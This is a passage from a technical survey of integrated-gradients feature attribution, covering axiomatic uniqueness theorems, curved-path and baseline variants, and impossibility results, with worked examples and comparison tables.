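The first characterization covers methods that use a single monotone path, which may depend on the input and the baseline but not on the function. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG is the only one of these methods that both preserves symmetry and satisfies affine scale invariance (ASI).

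Suppose that a model takes a temperature in Fahrenheit, with a baseline of 50 and an input of 68. An engineer adapts it to accept Celsius by adding a step that converts the temperature back to Fahrenheit. The baseline is now 10 and the input is 20, but nothing of substance has changed. ASI requires the attributions to stay the same. Formally, if T replaces xᵢ with cxᵢ + d for some c ≠ 0, then

A(x, x′, F) = A(T(x), T(x′), F∘T⁻¹),

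where F∘T⁻¹ is the model that first undoes the conversion and then applies F. Since c can be negative, the axiom also covers reversed scales, such as darkness instead of brightness.

The proof uses ASI to reduce every case to one in which symmetry applies:

1. If every feature changes, measure each one by the fraction of its journey that it has completed. The baseline becomes all zeros and the input all ones, and by ASI the attributions stay the same.
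2. Every pair of features now has equal baseline values and equal input values. Symmetry therefore forces each pair to stay equal along the path, which must be the diagonal.
3. Converting back to the original units stretches the diagonal into the straight line from x′ to x.

A feature that does not change cannot move on a monotone path, so it gets zero and the argument applies to the rest.

Step 2 follows the 2017 proof but closes the gap in its final inequality. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that while x₁ is greater than x₂, x₁ gets credit for less than half of the total increase and x₂ for more than half, however unevenly the two features change.

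Their path with the squared change as exponent shows why symmetry alone is not enough. From (0, 0) to (1, ½), the second feature's exponent is (½)² = ¼, so the path is (t, ½t^¼). For x₁x₂, the first feature gets

∫₀¹ ½t^¼ dt = 0.4,

and the second gets the remaining 0.1, while IG gives (0.25, 0.25). If the second feature is measured in units half as large, its input value becomes 1 and the path becomes the diagonal. The attributions are then (0.25, 0.25), so a mere change of unit has moved 0.15 from one feature to the other. ASI excludes this path, along with serial cost sharing.

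None of the other conditions can be dropped:

- The curve (t, t²), stretched to fit each pair of endpoints, satisfies ASI but does not preserve symmetry.
- The path that climbs to (1, 1) twice, with a return down the diagonal in between, satisfies both axioms when stretched in the same way, but it is not monotone.
- Shapley-Shubik satisfies both axioms but averages over several paths.

ASI is a reasonable requirement for networks because developers often rescale features before training, and an explanation should not depend on whether the rescaling happens inside the model or before it. The restriction to single paths is harder to defend, since its only justification is that using one path takes less computation. This theorem therefore gives no principled reason to prefer IG to Shapley-Shubik.

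### Proportionality

The second characterization does not assume that attributions come from integrating along a path. It covers any rule that takes a function, an input and a baseline and gives each feature a number. Among these baseline attribution methods, only integrated gradients satisfies linearity, affine scale invariance, completeness, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality.

Proportionality requires each feature's attribution to be proportional to its input value when the function has the form F(x) = G(x₁ + … + xₙ) and the baseline is zero. In Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's example, if the return on an investment depends only on the total amount invested, each investor's payout should be proportional to their stake.

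Dummy is missing from the list because the other axioms imply it. For example, F = x₁ is the difference (2x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + x₂). At the input (1, 1), measuring the first feature in units half as large turns 2x₁ + x₂ into a plain sum with input (2, 1), so its attributions are (2, 1). The attributions of x₁ + x₂ are (1, 1). By linearity, the attributions of F are (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0), so the dummy x₂ gets zero.

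For smooth functions, the printed proof uses affine scale invariance (ASI) to move the baseline to all zeros and the input to all ones. It then adds a linear term to make the function nondecreasing, which allows it to apply Friedman and Moulin's theorem that only the Aumann-Shapley method satisfies both scale invariance and proportionality. Finally, it subtracts the linear term. For ReLU networks, the proof bounds the attribution using smooth approximations. The result holds wherever integrated gradients (IG) exists.

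Proportionality excludes Shapley-Shubik, which assigned the two parties 19 and 45 for the cubic cost function instead of the proportional 16 and 48. This exclusion does not depend on computing time.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more sensible for cost sharing than for machine learning, and that its merits depend on the application. Costs can be added together because they are all in dollars, unlike model inputs such as a person's age and income.

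Combined with ASI, however, proportionality extends to weighted sums, which are common in networks. Consider the logistic model Sigmoid(x₁ + 3x₂) at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero. Before the sigmoid, the features contribute 1 and 3. The output rises from 0.5 to 0.982, and the two methods divide this increase as follows:

| Method | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.121 | 0.362 | 3.0 |
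| Shapley-Shubik | 0.130 | 0.352 | 2.7 |

Proportionality therefore means that the sigmoid must not change the relative importance of the features. Many users of a logistic model would probably want this. Someone who cares about how much each feature adds when it is introduced first or last might prefer Shapley-Shubik, which accounts for the flattening of the sigmoid.

### Symmetric monotonicity

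The third characterization also covers every baseline attribution method. Its decisive axiom, symmetric monotonicity, concerns a feature's credit per unit of change, Aᵢ/(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). If

∂F/∂xᵢ ≤ ∂G/∂xⱼ

everywhere in the box, then feature i's credit per unit for F must be no greater than feature j's credit per unit for G. A feature that does not change gets zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG is the only method for analytic functions that satisfies this axiom along with completeness, dummy and linearity. Their proof follows Young's work on cost allocation.

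The function F = x₁x₂² at (1, 1) illustrates the main step. Its slope in x₁ is x₂², which is also the slope of G = x₂³/3 in x₂. The axiom applies in both directions, so x₁'s credit for F equals x₂'s credit for G. By dummy and completeness, x₂ gets all of G's increase, which is ⅓, so x₁ gets ⅓ of F's increase. Completeness leaves the other ⅔ for x₂.

The same argument then gives the attributions for x₁²x₂. Its slope in x₁ is 2x₁x₂, which is also the slope of x₁x₂² in x₂, so x₁ gets ⅔. Repeating the argument determines the attributions of every product of powers, and linearity extends them to all polynomials. Polynomials can approximate any analytic function's slope as closely as needed, and monotonicity bounds the function's attribution between those of polynomials with slightly smaller and slightly larger slopes.

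Shapley-Shubik breaks the axiom because it gives x₁ half of F's increase but gives x₂ only ⅓ for G. The violation comes from comparing different features. If i and j are the same feature, every ensemble of monotone paths satisfies the axiom, since a larger slope at every point can only increase the credit per unit.

The requirement for one feature in two networks is easy to accept. If a pixel has at least as strong an effect everywhere in the second network, it should get at least as much credit there. The requirement for different features is stronger. A path method averages a feature's slope over the points on the path, with more weight on points where that feature moves faster. Two features with identical slopes always get equal credit per unit only if these weights are the same for both, so the features must move in proportion to each other. The axiom therefore comes close to assuming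 a straight-line path, although it isn't stated in terms of paths.

ReLU networks are not differentiable everywhere. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn address this by either adding non-decreasing positivity (NDP) to the axioms or stating symmetric monotonicity in terms of the change in output over a small step, which is defined even where the derivative is not. With either approach, IG is the only method that satisfies the axioms on the inputs where IG is defined.

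### The monomial rule

The fourth characterization starts from a rule for dividing monomials, which are products of powers such as x₁x₂². It comes from earlier work by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*. With a baseline of zero, the rule divides a monomial in proportion to the exponents:

credit to feature i = mᵢ/(m₁ + … + mₙ) · x₁^m₁ ⋯ xₙ^mₙ.

For a nonzero baseline x′, each xᵢ in the monomial becomes xᵢ − x′ᵢ. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients divides the value of x₁x₂² at (1, 1) in proportion to the exponents 1 and 2, so x₁ gets ⅓ and x₂ gets ⅔. Shapley-Shubik gives each feature ½.

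Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, where both features rise from 0 to 2. Shapley-Shubik splits the output of 2¹⁰¹ equally between the features, which they consider unsophisticated. The exponent rule gives x₁ a share of 100/101, which seems much more equitable to them because x₁ enters the product a hundred times.

The 2023 paper uses a similar rule to describe Shapley-Shubik. The rule first separates a function into the effects of single features and the interactions within each group of features. For example, in the function 5 + 2x₁² + sin x₂ + 3x₁x₂², the term 2x₁² belongs to x₁ alone, sin x₂ belongs to x₂ alone, and 3x₁x₂² is an interaction between them. Shapley-Shubik splits each interaction equally within its group. IG's split also depends on the form of the interaction, so the two methods differ in this example only on 3x₁x₂².

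Linearity extends the monomial rule to polynomials. A continuity condition completes the method by requiring the attributions of a function's Taylor polynomials to approach those of the function itself as the degree increases. For instance, the series for exp(x₁x₂²) − 1 contains only powers of x₁x₂², and the rule divides each power between x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 1 to 2. At (1, 1), x₁ therefore gets (e − 1)/3 ≈ 0.573 and x₂ gets 2(e − 1)/3 ≈ 1.146.

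The 2025 statement of the theorem omits linearity, although the paper's summary table and the 2023 version include it. Linearity is necessary because without it, a method could follow the exponent rule for single monomials and split the increase equally for every other function.

The continuity condition is also too strong as stated. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn assume that the Taylor approximations of every analytic function converge throughout the box, but some do not. The sigmoid's Taylor series around 0 converges only for inputs between −π and π. At x = 4 the sigmoid is 0.98, while its Taylor approximations of degree 1, 3, 5 and 7 are 1.5, 0.17, 2.3 and −1.15. By completeness, IG's attributions for these approximations also diverge, so IG itself fails the condition. The theorem needs a narrower class of functions whose Taylor series converge everywhere, such as those built from polynomials,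 exponentials and sines.

Of the four decisive axioms, the exponent rule comes closest to assuming the answer, since it specifies IG's attributions for every monomial. It also depends on how a feature is recorded. Suppose x₁ is the price of land per square metre and x₂ is the side of a square plot, so the plot costs x₁x₂². At (1, 1), the rule assigns ⅓ to the price and ⅔ to the side. If the database records the plot's area u instead, the cost is x₁u and each feature gets ½. This is consistent with ASI, because squaring is not a change of unit. Shapley-Shubik gives each feature ½ in both cases, since it uses only the features' initial and final values.

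### The softplus limit

The monomial theorem covers only analytic functions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn connect IG on these functions to IG on ReLU networks through a limit result. They replace each ReLU with a softplus unit that approaches it as α grows. The result holds because the smoothed network's gradient approaches the original network's gradient everywhere outside a set of zero volume.

The minimum function x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3) gives an example:

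| α | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.717 | 0.849 |
| 10 | 0.965 | 0.104 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.010 |
| Original network | 1 | 0 |

The result concerns only IG, so it does not rule out other methods for ReLU networks. The earlier method that adjusts IG only at kinks agrees with IG on every smooth function, but it gives (2, −1) for this minimum. NDP excludes that method because the minimum never falls as its inputs rise, so neither attribution can be negative. The third characterization therefore needs NDP, or the small-step version of monotonicity, to extend beyond analytic functions.

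### The four lists compared

The table adapts the summary by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn. "Built in" marks axioms that every monotone path method satisfies.

| | Single path | Proportionality | Symmetric monotonicity | Monomial rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods covered | Single monotone paths | All baseline methods | All baseline methods | All baseline methods |
| Functions covered | Analytic and ReLU | Analytic and ReLU | Analytic and ReLU | Analytic, with convergent Taylor series |
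| Linearity | Built in | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Completeness | Built in | Assumed | Assumed | – |
| Dummy | Built in | – | Assumed | – |
| NDP | Built in | Assumed | For ReLU networks | – |
| ASI | Assumed | Assumed | – | – |
| Decisive axiom | Symmetry-preserving, with ASI | Proportionality | Symmetric monotonicity | Exponent rule, with continuity |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that attribution has a single best method, any more than cost sharing does. In their view, the decisive axioms indicate when IG is preferable, and other axioms may favour other methods in other contexts.

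### Consistency under coordinate changes

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) used IG to measure how strongly the features in one hidden layer affect those in the next. They chose IG because they considered it the only method that satisfies implementation invariance, completeness, sensitivity, linearity and consistency under coordinate transformations.

The last property matters for hidden layers because their coordinates are partly arbitrary. An engineer can rotate the axes of a layer's activations and adjust the next layer's weights so that the network still computes the same function. If the rotation points one axis from the baseline to the actual activation, the two differ only in that coordinate, so it should get all the credit.

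The uniqueness argument has two steps. First, by Friedman's theorem, the other axioms are supposed to leave only averages of monotone paths. Consistency is then supposed to eliminate every path but the straight line. The first step repeats the 2017 mistake of omitting NDP. It is false without that axiom but holds once it is added.

The second step depends on what stays fixed when the axes change. For example, if the baseline is (0, 0), the input is (1, 1) and the new coordinates are u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₂ − x₁, then v is 0 at both the baseline and the input.

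If a method can use a different path in the new coordinates, consistency rules out very few methods. Because v cannot change along a monotone path, every monotone path method assigns the entire attribution to u. Shapley-Shubik therefore passes this test, as IG does, and the uniqueness claim fails even with NDP.

The requirement is much stronger if the method must keep the same curve when the axes change. On the curve (t, t²), v dips to −¼ and returns to 0. For the function uv², it gets

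∫ 2uv dv = −1/15,

although both v and the function are 0 at the two ends. On the straight line v never moves, so it gets nothing. Shapley-Shubik fails this version of the test, since its two paths each give v a credit of −⅔.

Under this stronger reading, consistency forces the attributions to equal IG's, even for paths that are not monotone. Suppose that v gets no credit for any smooth function:

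1. Any smooth function g is the slope in v of some other function, so ∫ g dv = 0 along the path.
2. Any g is also the slope in u of some function H. Since v gets nothing for H, u gets the whole change in H. This change equals the integral of g along the straight line, where v stays at 0. So ∫ g du is the same on the path as on the straight line.
3. Since x₁ = (u − v)/2, the credit to x₁ is ½∫ ∂F/∂x₁ du − ½∫ ∂F/∂x₁ dv. The second integral is zero and the first has its straight-line value, so x₁ gets the same credit as under IG. The same reasoning applies to x₂.

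The proof also works for averages over paths. NDP is therefore needed only for the first step, which establishes that the method comes from paths, and is unnecessary if one assumes a path method from the start.

This gives IG an advantage over Shapley-Shubik that does not depend on computing time, at least inside a network. The argument is weaker for input features, because rotating the feature axes for a loan application would mix age with income, and few people would want explanations based on such mixtures.

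### Do the theorems assume the path?

Sarpong and Commey caution that each characterization "fixes the attribution class and the path in advance", which is only partly right. The single-path theorem restricts the class of methods but leaves the path open and derives the straight line. The proportionality and monotonicity theorems assume no path. They start from any rule that uses the function, the input and the baseline, and derive both the path integral and the straight line from the axioms.

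The class of baseline methods excludes rival methods that depend on the implementation, such as DeepLIFT and most versions of LRP. Apart from this restriction, the strong assumptions in these two theorems are the axioms. A critic of IG has to reject one of the axioms, and can do so without discussing paths.

The caution does apply to the March 2026 theorem in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, which assumes a given path and leaves the choice of path as the remaining question.

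## Curved paths and the choice of baseline, 2020 to 2026

All four sets of axioms published in 2025 lead to the straight-line path, yet researchers have spent much of the period since 2020 trying to replace it. Their main complaint is that, on photographs, integrated gradients (IG) often assigns credit to background pixels unrelated to the predicted class.

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, traced part of this noise to the path. In one of their examples, the classifier's output hardly changes over the last 70% of the straight line, even though its gradient stays large, because the gradient points mostly across the line. Suppose the partial derivatives at some point are 5 and −5 and both features rise by 0.01. The output stays the same, but the first feature is credited with 0.05 and the second with −0.05. The paper found that gradients at different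 points on the line tend to be correlated, so these credits can accumulate instead of cancelling over later steps.

The other complaint is that the dimmed photographs along the path may be unlike the training data, so the classifier's gradients on them may be poor evidence of how it treats real photographs.

### Blur IG

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan proposed Blur IG in 2020, in the same paper as their failed uniqueness claim. Its path starts from a heavily blurred copy of the input image and gradually removes the blur. This avoids the information that an unrelated baseline, such as a black image, might introduce.

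The path depends on the photograph but not on the classifier, so Blur IG keeps completeness, linearity and dummy. However, the path is not monotone. In a long row of black pixels with a single white pixel of value 1, heavy blur brings every pixel close to 0. As the blur shrinks to a standard deviation of one pixel, the white pixel rises to 0.40 and the pixels next to it rise to 0.24. Those neighbours then fall back to 0 as the rest of the blur is removed.

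Two straight segments, from (0, 0) to (0.40, 0.24) and then to (1, 0), approximate this path. For a function that multiplies the two pixel values, this approximation attributes 0.12 to the white pixel and −0.12 to its neighbour. IG attributes zero to both because the neighbour stays black along its straight path. Blur IG therefore breaks non-decreasing positivity (NDP). It also breaks symmetry, since two pixels with the same initial and final values can change differently along the path if their surroundings differ.

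### Guided IG and the loss of linearity

In Guided IG, the path depends on the classifier. At each step, the method moves only the features with the smallest partial derivatives in absolute value, in practice the lowest 10%, among those that have not yet reached their input values. This postpones changes to the most sensitive pixels. A variant keeps the path from straying too far from the straight line by making the two meet at a fixed number of points, called anchors.

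Kapishnikov and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring pixels lay inside areas that people had marked as the object or, on retina scans, as relevant to the diagnosis. On this test, a score of 0.5 corresponds to chance and 1 to a perfect ranking. They used 3,965 ImageNet photographs, 5,000 from Open Images and 165 retina scans, with a black baseline for the methods that need one.

| Method | ImageNet (Inception network) | Open Images | Retina scans |
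|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Blur IG | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
| Guided IG | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

The edge detector does not use the classifier, yet it beats IG on Open Images. The test therefore partly gives higher scores to maps that trace visible objects, whether or not the classifier relies on them. A second test avoids human markings by revealing the highest-ranked regions first and measuring how soon the classifier's confidence recovers. On the same ImageNet network, IG scored 0.499, Blur IG 0.501 and Guided IG 0.516, or 0.546 with 20 anchors. The edge detector scored 0.371. Guided IG's advantage is smaller on this test, but it is better evidence that the maps show what the classifier relies on.

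Guided IG satisfies completeness, as every path method does. It also satisfies implementation invariance, because its rule uses only the function's derivatives, and sensitivity(a) and NDP, because its path is monotone. Kapishnikov and colleagues also prove symmetry and leave additivity for further study.

Additivity fails, so linearity does too, as with the earlier rule that moves the most influential feature first. This is easy to check with a simplified version of Guided IG's rule that first moves the feature with the smaller slope at the baseline. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1).

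| Function | Slopes at the baseline | First to move | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = x₁x₂ + x₁ | (1, 0) | x₂ | (2, 0) |
| G = 2x₂ | (0, 2) | x₁ | (0, 2) |
| F + G | (1, 2) | x₁ | (1, 3) |

Linearity requires (2, 2) for F + G. Each row is complete and depends only on the function, so the other two properties still hold. Guided IG's full rule, which rechecks the slopes at every step, gives the same three results.

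The problem again arises because the path depends on the function F. The corrected uniqueness theorem of 2022 implies that no better rule for choosing a path based on F can avoid it. A method that chooses a monotone path based on F still satisfies completeness, dummy and NDP. If it were also linear, it would have to give the same attributions as an ensemble of paths chosen independently of F, so using F to choose the path would make no difference.

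This affects anyone who averages the scores of several networks, because explaining the averaged score no longer gives the same result as averaging the networks' individual explanations.

Guided IG can also be unstable on smooth functions. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the slopes stay equal and each feature gets ½. At (1, 1.001), the first small step makes x₂ slightly larger than x₁, so the slope in x₂ is smaller. The rule then moves x₂ all the way to its input value, and x₁ gets almost all the credit. At (1, 0.999), x₂ gets almost all the credit. IG gives each feature about half in all three cases.

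### Geodesic IG and the axiom against cancellation

Geodesic IG, the method in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, measures a path's length by how much the output moves along it,

L = ∫₀¹ |∇F(γ(t)) · γ′(t)| dt,

and looks for the shortest path, or geodesic. If the output rises by 3 and then falls by 2, the path has a length of 5. The intention is to steer around regions where the gradient is large.

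The paper motivates this with a small classifier that separates two crescents of points. Deep inside a crescent the output is nearly constant, but IG gives some points there a large positive attribution for one coordinate and a large negative one for the other. The proposed remedy is a new axiom, No-Cancellation Completeness, which requires the absolute values of the attributions to add up to the absolute change in output:

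|A₁| + … + |Aₙ| = |F(x) − F(x′)|.

The paper's main theorem states that a path satisfies this axiom if and only if it is the geodesic. The linear function F = 2x₁ − x₂ is a counterexample. Every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives the attributions (2, −1), whose absolute values add up to 3, but the output changes by only 1. The straight line is a geodesic, or shortest path, because the output rises steadily along it from 0 to 1, yet it still breaks the axiom.

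The proof wrongly assumes that a geodesic always follows the gradient. Here the gradient points along (2, −1), so a path that follows it from (0, 0) never reaches (1, 1). Under the paper's definition of length, any path along which the output never switches between rising and falling is a shortest path, and there are usually many of them.

The axiom is also questionable in itself. Completeness, linearity and dummy together force attributions of (2, −1) for this function, so no method can satisfy all three as well as the new axiom. If x₁ is an applicant's income and x₂ is their debt, a useful explanation should show that the debt lowered the score.

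For the 2017 axioms, the paper relies on a result about path methods that assumes the path is chosen without regard to F. This method's path depends on F, so the result does not establish linearity. Sensitivity(a) is also doubtful. The paper praises the method for highlighting black fighter jets against a black baseline, where IG gives black pixels no credit. But a pixel that starts and ends black can get credit only if the path brightens it and then darkens it again. Such a path is not monotone, so sensitivity(a) and NDP are no longer guaranteed.

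Finding a true geodesic for a photograph is impractical, so the image experiment optimises a path to balance staying near the straight line against avoiding large gradients. On 100 photographs from Pascal VOC, the researchers hid increasing shares of the highest-ranked pixels, from 1% to 65%, and measured the fall in the classifier's probability. Geodesic IG scored 0.27, IG 0.21 and a random ranking 0.16. The improvement is considerable, although the paper gives no confidence intervals. Geodesic IG took about 840 seconds per photograph, compared with one second for IG.

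### Transport geodesics

*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* takes the path from a generative model, independently of the classifier. Such a model turns random noise into realistic images by moving it along a learned flow. To explain the classifier's output for a photograph, the method runs the flow backwards to find the noise image that leads to the photograph, then integrates the classifier's gradient along the flow from that noise image to the photograph.

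Many flows turn the same noise distribution into the same image distribution. The paper's ideal is the one with the least average squared speed, which pairs noise with images so that the average squared distance between them is as small as possible. In one dimension, if the noise is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the data from 2 to 4, the best pairing sends z to 2 + 2z, so the input 3 gets the baseline 0.5.

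Under the ideal flow, every point travels in a straight line at constant speed, so the ideal method is IG with a separate baseline for each input. Learned flows bend slightly. On small CIFAR-10 photographs, their paths were about 2% longer than the straight line between their endpoints.

The researchers tested whether this bending helps by comparing the learned path with a straight line between the same endpoints. They scored both on a subset of CIFAR-10 by deleting the highest-ranked pixels (lower is better) or inserting them (higher is better).

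| Baseline and path | Deletion (black) | Deletion (blur) | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline, straight line | 0.1825 | 0.3866 | 0.4179 |
| Matched noise, learned path | 0.1795 | 0.3134 | 0.4303 |
| Matched noise, straight line | 0.1727 | 0.3010 | 0.4286 |

Changing the baseline accounts for most of the improvement. With the matched baseline, the straight line does slightly better on both deletion tests and the learned path does slightly better on insertion.

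Linearity still holds because the classifier does not influence the path. Affine scale invariance (ASI) generally fails, even in the ideal case, because the pairing minimises distances, which depend on the units used for each feature.

### The fixed-path theorem

The same paper's uniqueness theorem for the path integral along a given path concerns a feature's trace, the rate at which the integral credits it at time t:

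hᵢ(t) = ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t).

The listed axioms are completeness, linearity, zero attribution for a feature whose trace is always zero, and invariance to the speed at which the path is traversed. A further axiom requires a feature's attribution to depend on F only through that feature's own trace, and to vary continuously with that trace.

The theorem also assumes separability. For every trace that a feature can have, there must be a function that gives this feature the same trace and gives every other feature a trace of zero. The example F = x₁x₂ on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) shows how the proof uses this:

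1. The trace of x₁ is t, because ∂F/∂x₁ = x₂ = t and x₁ moves at speed 1.
2. The function g = x₁x₂ − ½x₂² gives x₁ the same trace. Its partial derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁ − x₂, which is zero on the diagonal, so the trace of x₂ is zero.
3. For g, x₂ therefore gets nothing, and by completeness x₁ gets the whole increase of ½.
4. Since x₁ has the same trace under F and g, it gets ½ for F as well. This is the value of the path integral.

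The proof does not use linearity, continuity or the axiom about pace. It relies mainly on the requirement that credit depend only on the trace. This requirement excludes, for instance, the earlier counterexample that adds a mixed derivative to IG. On the diagonal, x₁ has the same trace for x₁x₂ as for ½x₁², but the mixed derivative is 1 for the first function and 0 for the second.

Separability can fail when a path crosses itself. For example, a clockwise loop around the unit square gives x₁ a credit of 1 for x₁x₂. A function with the same trace for x₁ and none for x₂ would have to rise by 1 around the loop and also return to its starting value, so no such function exists. The path integral still exists on such a loop, but the theorem does not apply.

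The theorem does not determine the path, the baseline, or whether to average over several paths. It supports the last step of Guided IG as much as it supports IG.

### Causal IG

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) keeps the points of the straight line but assigns attribution differently. Its main application is gene activity, where a transcription factor, a type of protein, can switch on a target gene. If a model's output depends directly only on the target gene, ordinary IG assigns zero attribution to the transcription factor, even though it may have caused the whole change.

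Causal IG requires a diagram of which features influence which. It fits a model that predicts each feature from its direct causes, then splits the feature's movement into a predicted part and a remainder. It credits the remainder to the feature itself and the predicted part to the feature's causes.

Suppose that F = x₂ and each unit of the factor x₁ adds 2 units to the target x₂. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), IG attributes 0 units to x₁ and 3 to x₂, while Causal IG attributes 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. Causal IG breaks the dummy axiom by design, because it gives x₁ credit even though F does not depend on x₁.

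Michiels and colleagues prove completeness without further conditions. They prove linearity and implementation invariance for models that share the same causal diagram and mechanisms, and symmetry for features that also play the same causal role. They prove sensitivity(a) only for the direct part of the attribution, and the total attribution can violate it. With the same causal rule, let F = 2x₁ − x₂ and let the input be (1, 0). Only x₁ has changed, but its total attribution is 0, the sum of 2 directly and −2 through x₂. The unchanged x₂ gets 2, because it stayed at 0 when the causal rule implied a rise to 2.

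In their main experiment, they generated artificial data with 100 to 1,000 features and known causal effects, and explained 100 samples in each of five runs. For features with no causes of their own, Causal IG's ranking agreed almost perfectly with the ranking by true effect. A causal version of the Shapley value came close but needed far more computation, and IG did much worse. They gave both causal methods the exact causal mechanisms, which are rarely known in practice. They recommend Causal IG for studying the process that produced the data and advise against using it to debug a model.

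The table compares the five methods. The last column also includes losses that follow from the examples above.

| Method | Axioms claimed or proved | Axioms lost |
|---|---|---|
| Blur IG | Completeness, linearity, dummy | Symmetry, NDP |
| Guided IG | Completeness, sensitivity(a), dummy, symmetry, implementation invariance | Linearity |
| Geodesic IG | The 2017 axioms and no cancellation | Linearity, no cancellation; also sensitivity(a) and NDP if the path turns back |
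| Transport geodesics | Completeness, linearity and dummy on a given path | ASI; also sensitivity(a) and NDP if a learned path turns back |
| Causal IG | Completeness; linearity, symmetry and implementation invariance under conditions; sensitivity(a) for the direct part | Dummy, sensitivity(a) for the total |

### The baseline and the constant-shift test

Every theorem about the straight line assumes a given baseline, but changing the baseline can matter more than curving the path. In tests by Kapishnikov and colleagues, replacing a black baseline with an average over two random ones raised IG's score from 0.557 to 0.600 on Open Images but lowered it from 0.833 to 0.791 on retina scans.

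The choice of baseline can determine whether the nodes that IG ranks as important raise or lower the prediction. Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, tested IG on artificial graphs by blanking out the nodes it ranked as important. In one set of graphs, the prediction fell by 0.021 on average when IG used a uniformly random baseline. It rose by 0.055 when IG used a zero baseline, which means the nodes selected with that baseline had been lowering the prediction.

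The meaning of a zero baseline depends on how the data are encoded. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of this in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. They took a network that classifies handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, adjusting the first-layer biases to compensate. The two networks give the same output for every picture, so Kindermans and colleagues required their attributions to match. IG failed this test with a baseline of zero and passed when the baseline was a black image in both encodings.

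Two pixels are enough to reproduce the failure. Let F = 2x₁ + 3x₂, where the first pixel is white and the second is black.

| Encoding | Input | Baseline | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black = 0, white = 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0), black | (2, 0) |
| Black = −1, white = 0 | (0, −1) | (0, 0), white | (0, −3) |
| Black = −1, white = 0 | (0, −1) | (−1, −1), black | (2, 0) |

IG satisfies ASI, but ASI does not prevent this. It guarantees equal attributions only if the baseline shifts along with the input and the model, as in the third row. A user who keeps zero as the baseline after the shift is comparing the input with a white image instead of a black one. ASI helps only a user who chooses the baseline for its meaning and converts it like any other input.

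### Many baselines at once

A baseline chosen for its meaning can still leave relevant pixels without credit. A black baseline, for example, gives zero attribution to a blackbird's black pixels. A common response is to average the attributions over several baselines, such as black and white images or a sample of the training data, but this can give zero attribution to other relevant pixels instead. For F = 2x₁ and a mid-grey pixel x₁ = 0.5, a black baseline gives an attribution of 1 and a white one gives −1, so the average is 0.

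Lundstrom and colleagues showed in 2022 that the axioms for a single baseline have counterparts for a probability distribution of baselines, D. For averaged IG, they can be stated as follows:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to F(x) minus the average output over D.
- **Sensitivity(a):** if every baseline in D matches the input except in feature i, and F(x) differs from the average output over D, feature i gets a nonzero attribution.
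- **Symmetry:** if swapping two features changes neither F nor D, and the features have equal values in the input, they get equal attributions.
- **NDP:** if F never falls on the way from any baseline in D to the input, no attribution is negative.
- **Linearity, dummy and implementation invariance** keep their usual wording, with D held fixed.

Each follows from averaging the single-baseline version. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) give attributions of (½, ½) and (0, 1). If D weights the two baselines equally, the averaged attributions are (¼, ¾). These add up to 1, but they are unequal because D is not symmetric in the two features. Adding (0, 1) as a third baseline, with the same weight as (1, 0), makes them equal.

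None of these axioms determines D. Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, take a more radical approach and build the baseline from the model itself. They start from the photograph and alter it step by step until the network's internal representation resembles that of an image from another class. The altered image becomes the baseline, and the steps become the path. This keeps the comparison relevant to the network's decision, but two networks can then have different baselines for the same photograph. IG² therefore violates linearity more seriously than Guided IG does, because the total to be divided now depends on a baseline that varies with the model.

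### Questions that attributions cannot answer

Better paths and baselines do not remove a more basic limit. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what a user can infer about a model from its attributions. They considered questions about the model's behaviour near the input:

- **Recourse:** would a small increase in this feature raise the output or lower it?
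- **Spurious features:** does the output depend on this feature at all for inputs like this one?

They proved that for such questions, complete and linear methods can do no better than random guessing. Three functions of a single feature, with baseline 0 and input 1, illustrate the reason:

| Function | Change in output from 0 to 1 | Attribution | Effect of a small increase at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
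| x | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| 3x − 4 ReLU(x − ½) | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x) | 1 | 1 | No effect |

Completeness requires all three attributions to be 1, so someone who sees only the attribution must give the same answer for all three functions, or choose at random with the same odds. If they answer "rises" with probability p, they are right about the first function with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, because the attributions for a sum of one-feature functions are the sums of the attributions for each function.

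The theorem requires a class of possible models rich enough to change a function between the baseline and the input without changing it near the input, as ReLU networks can. It also requires the question to concern a region small enough to leave room for such changes. If the user already knows that the model is linear, dividing an attribution by the change in the feature gives the slope, and both questions have an answer. The theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not imply that attributions are uninformative for every trained network.

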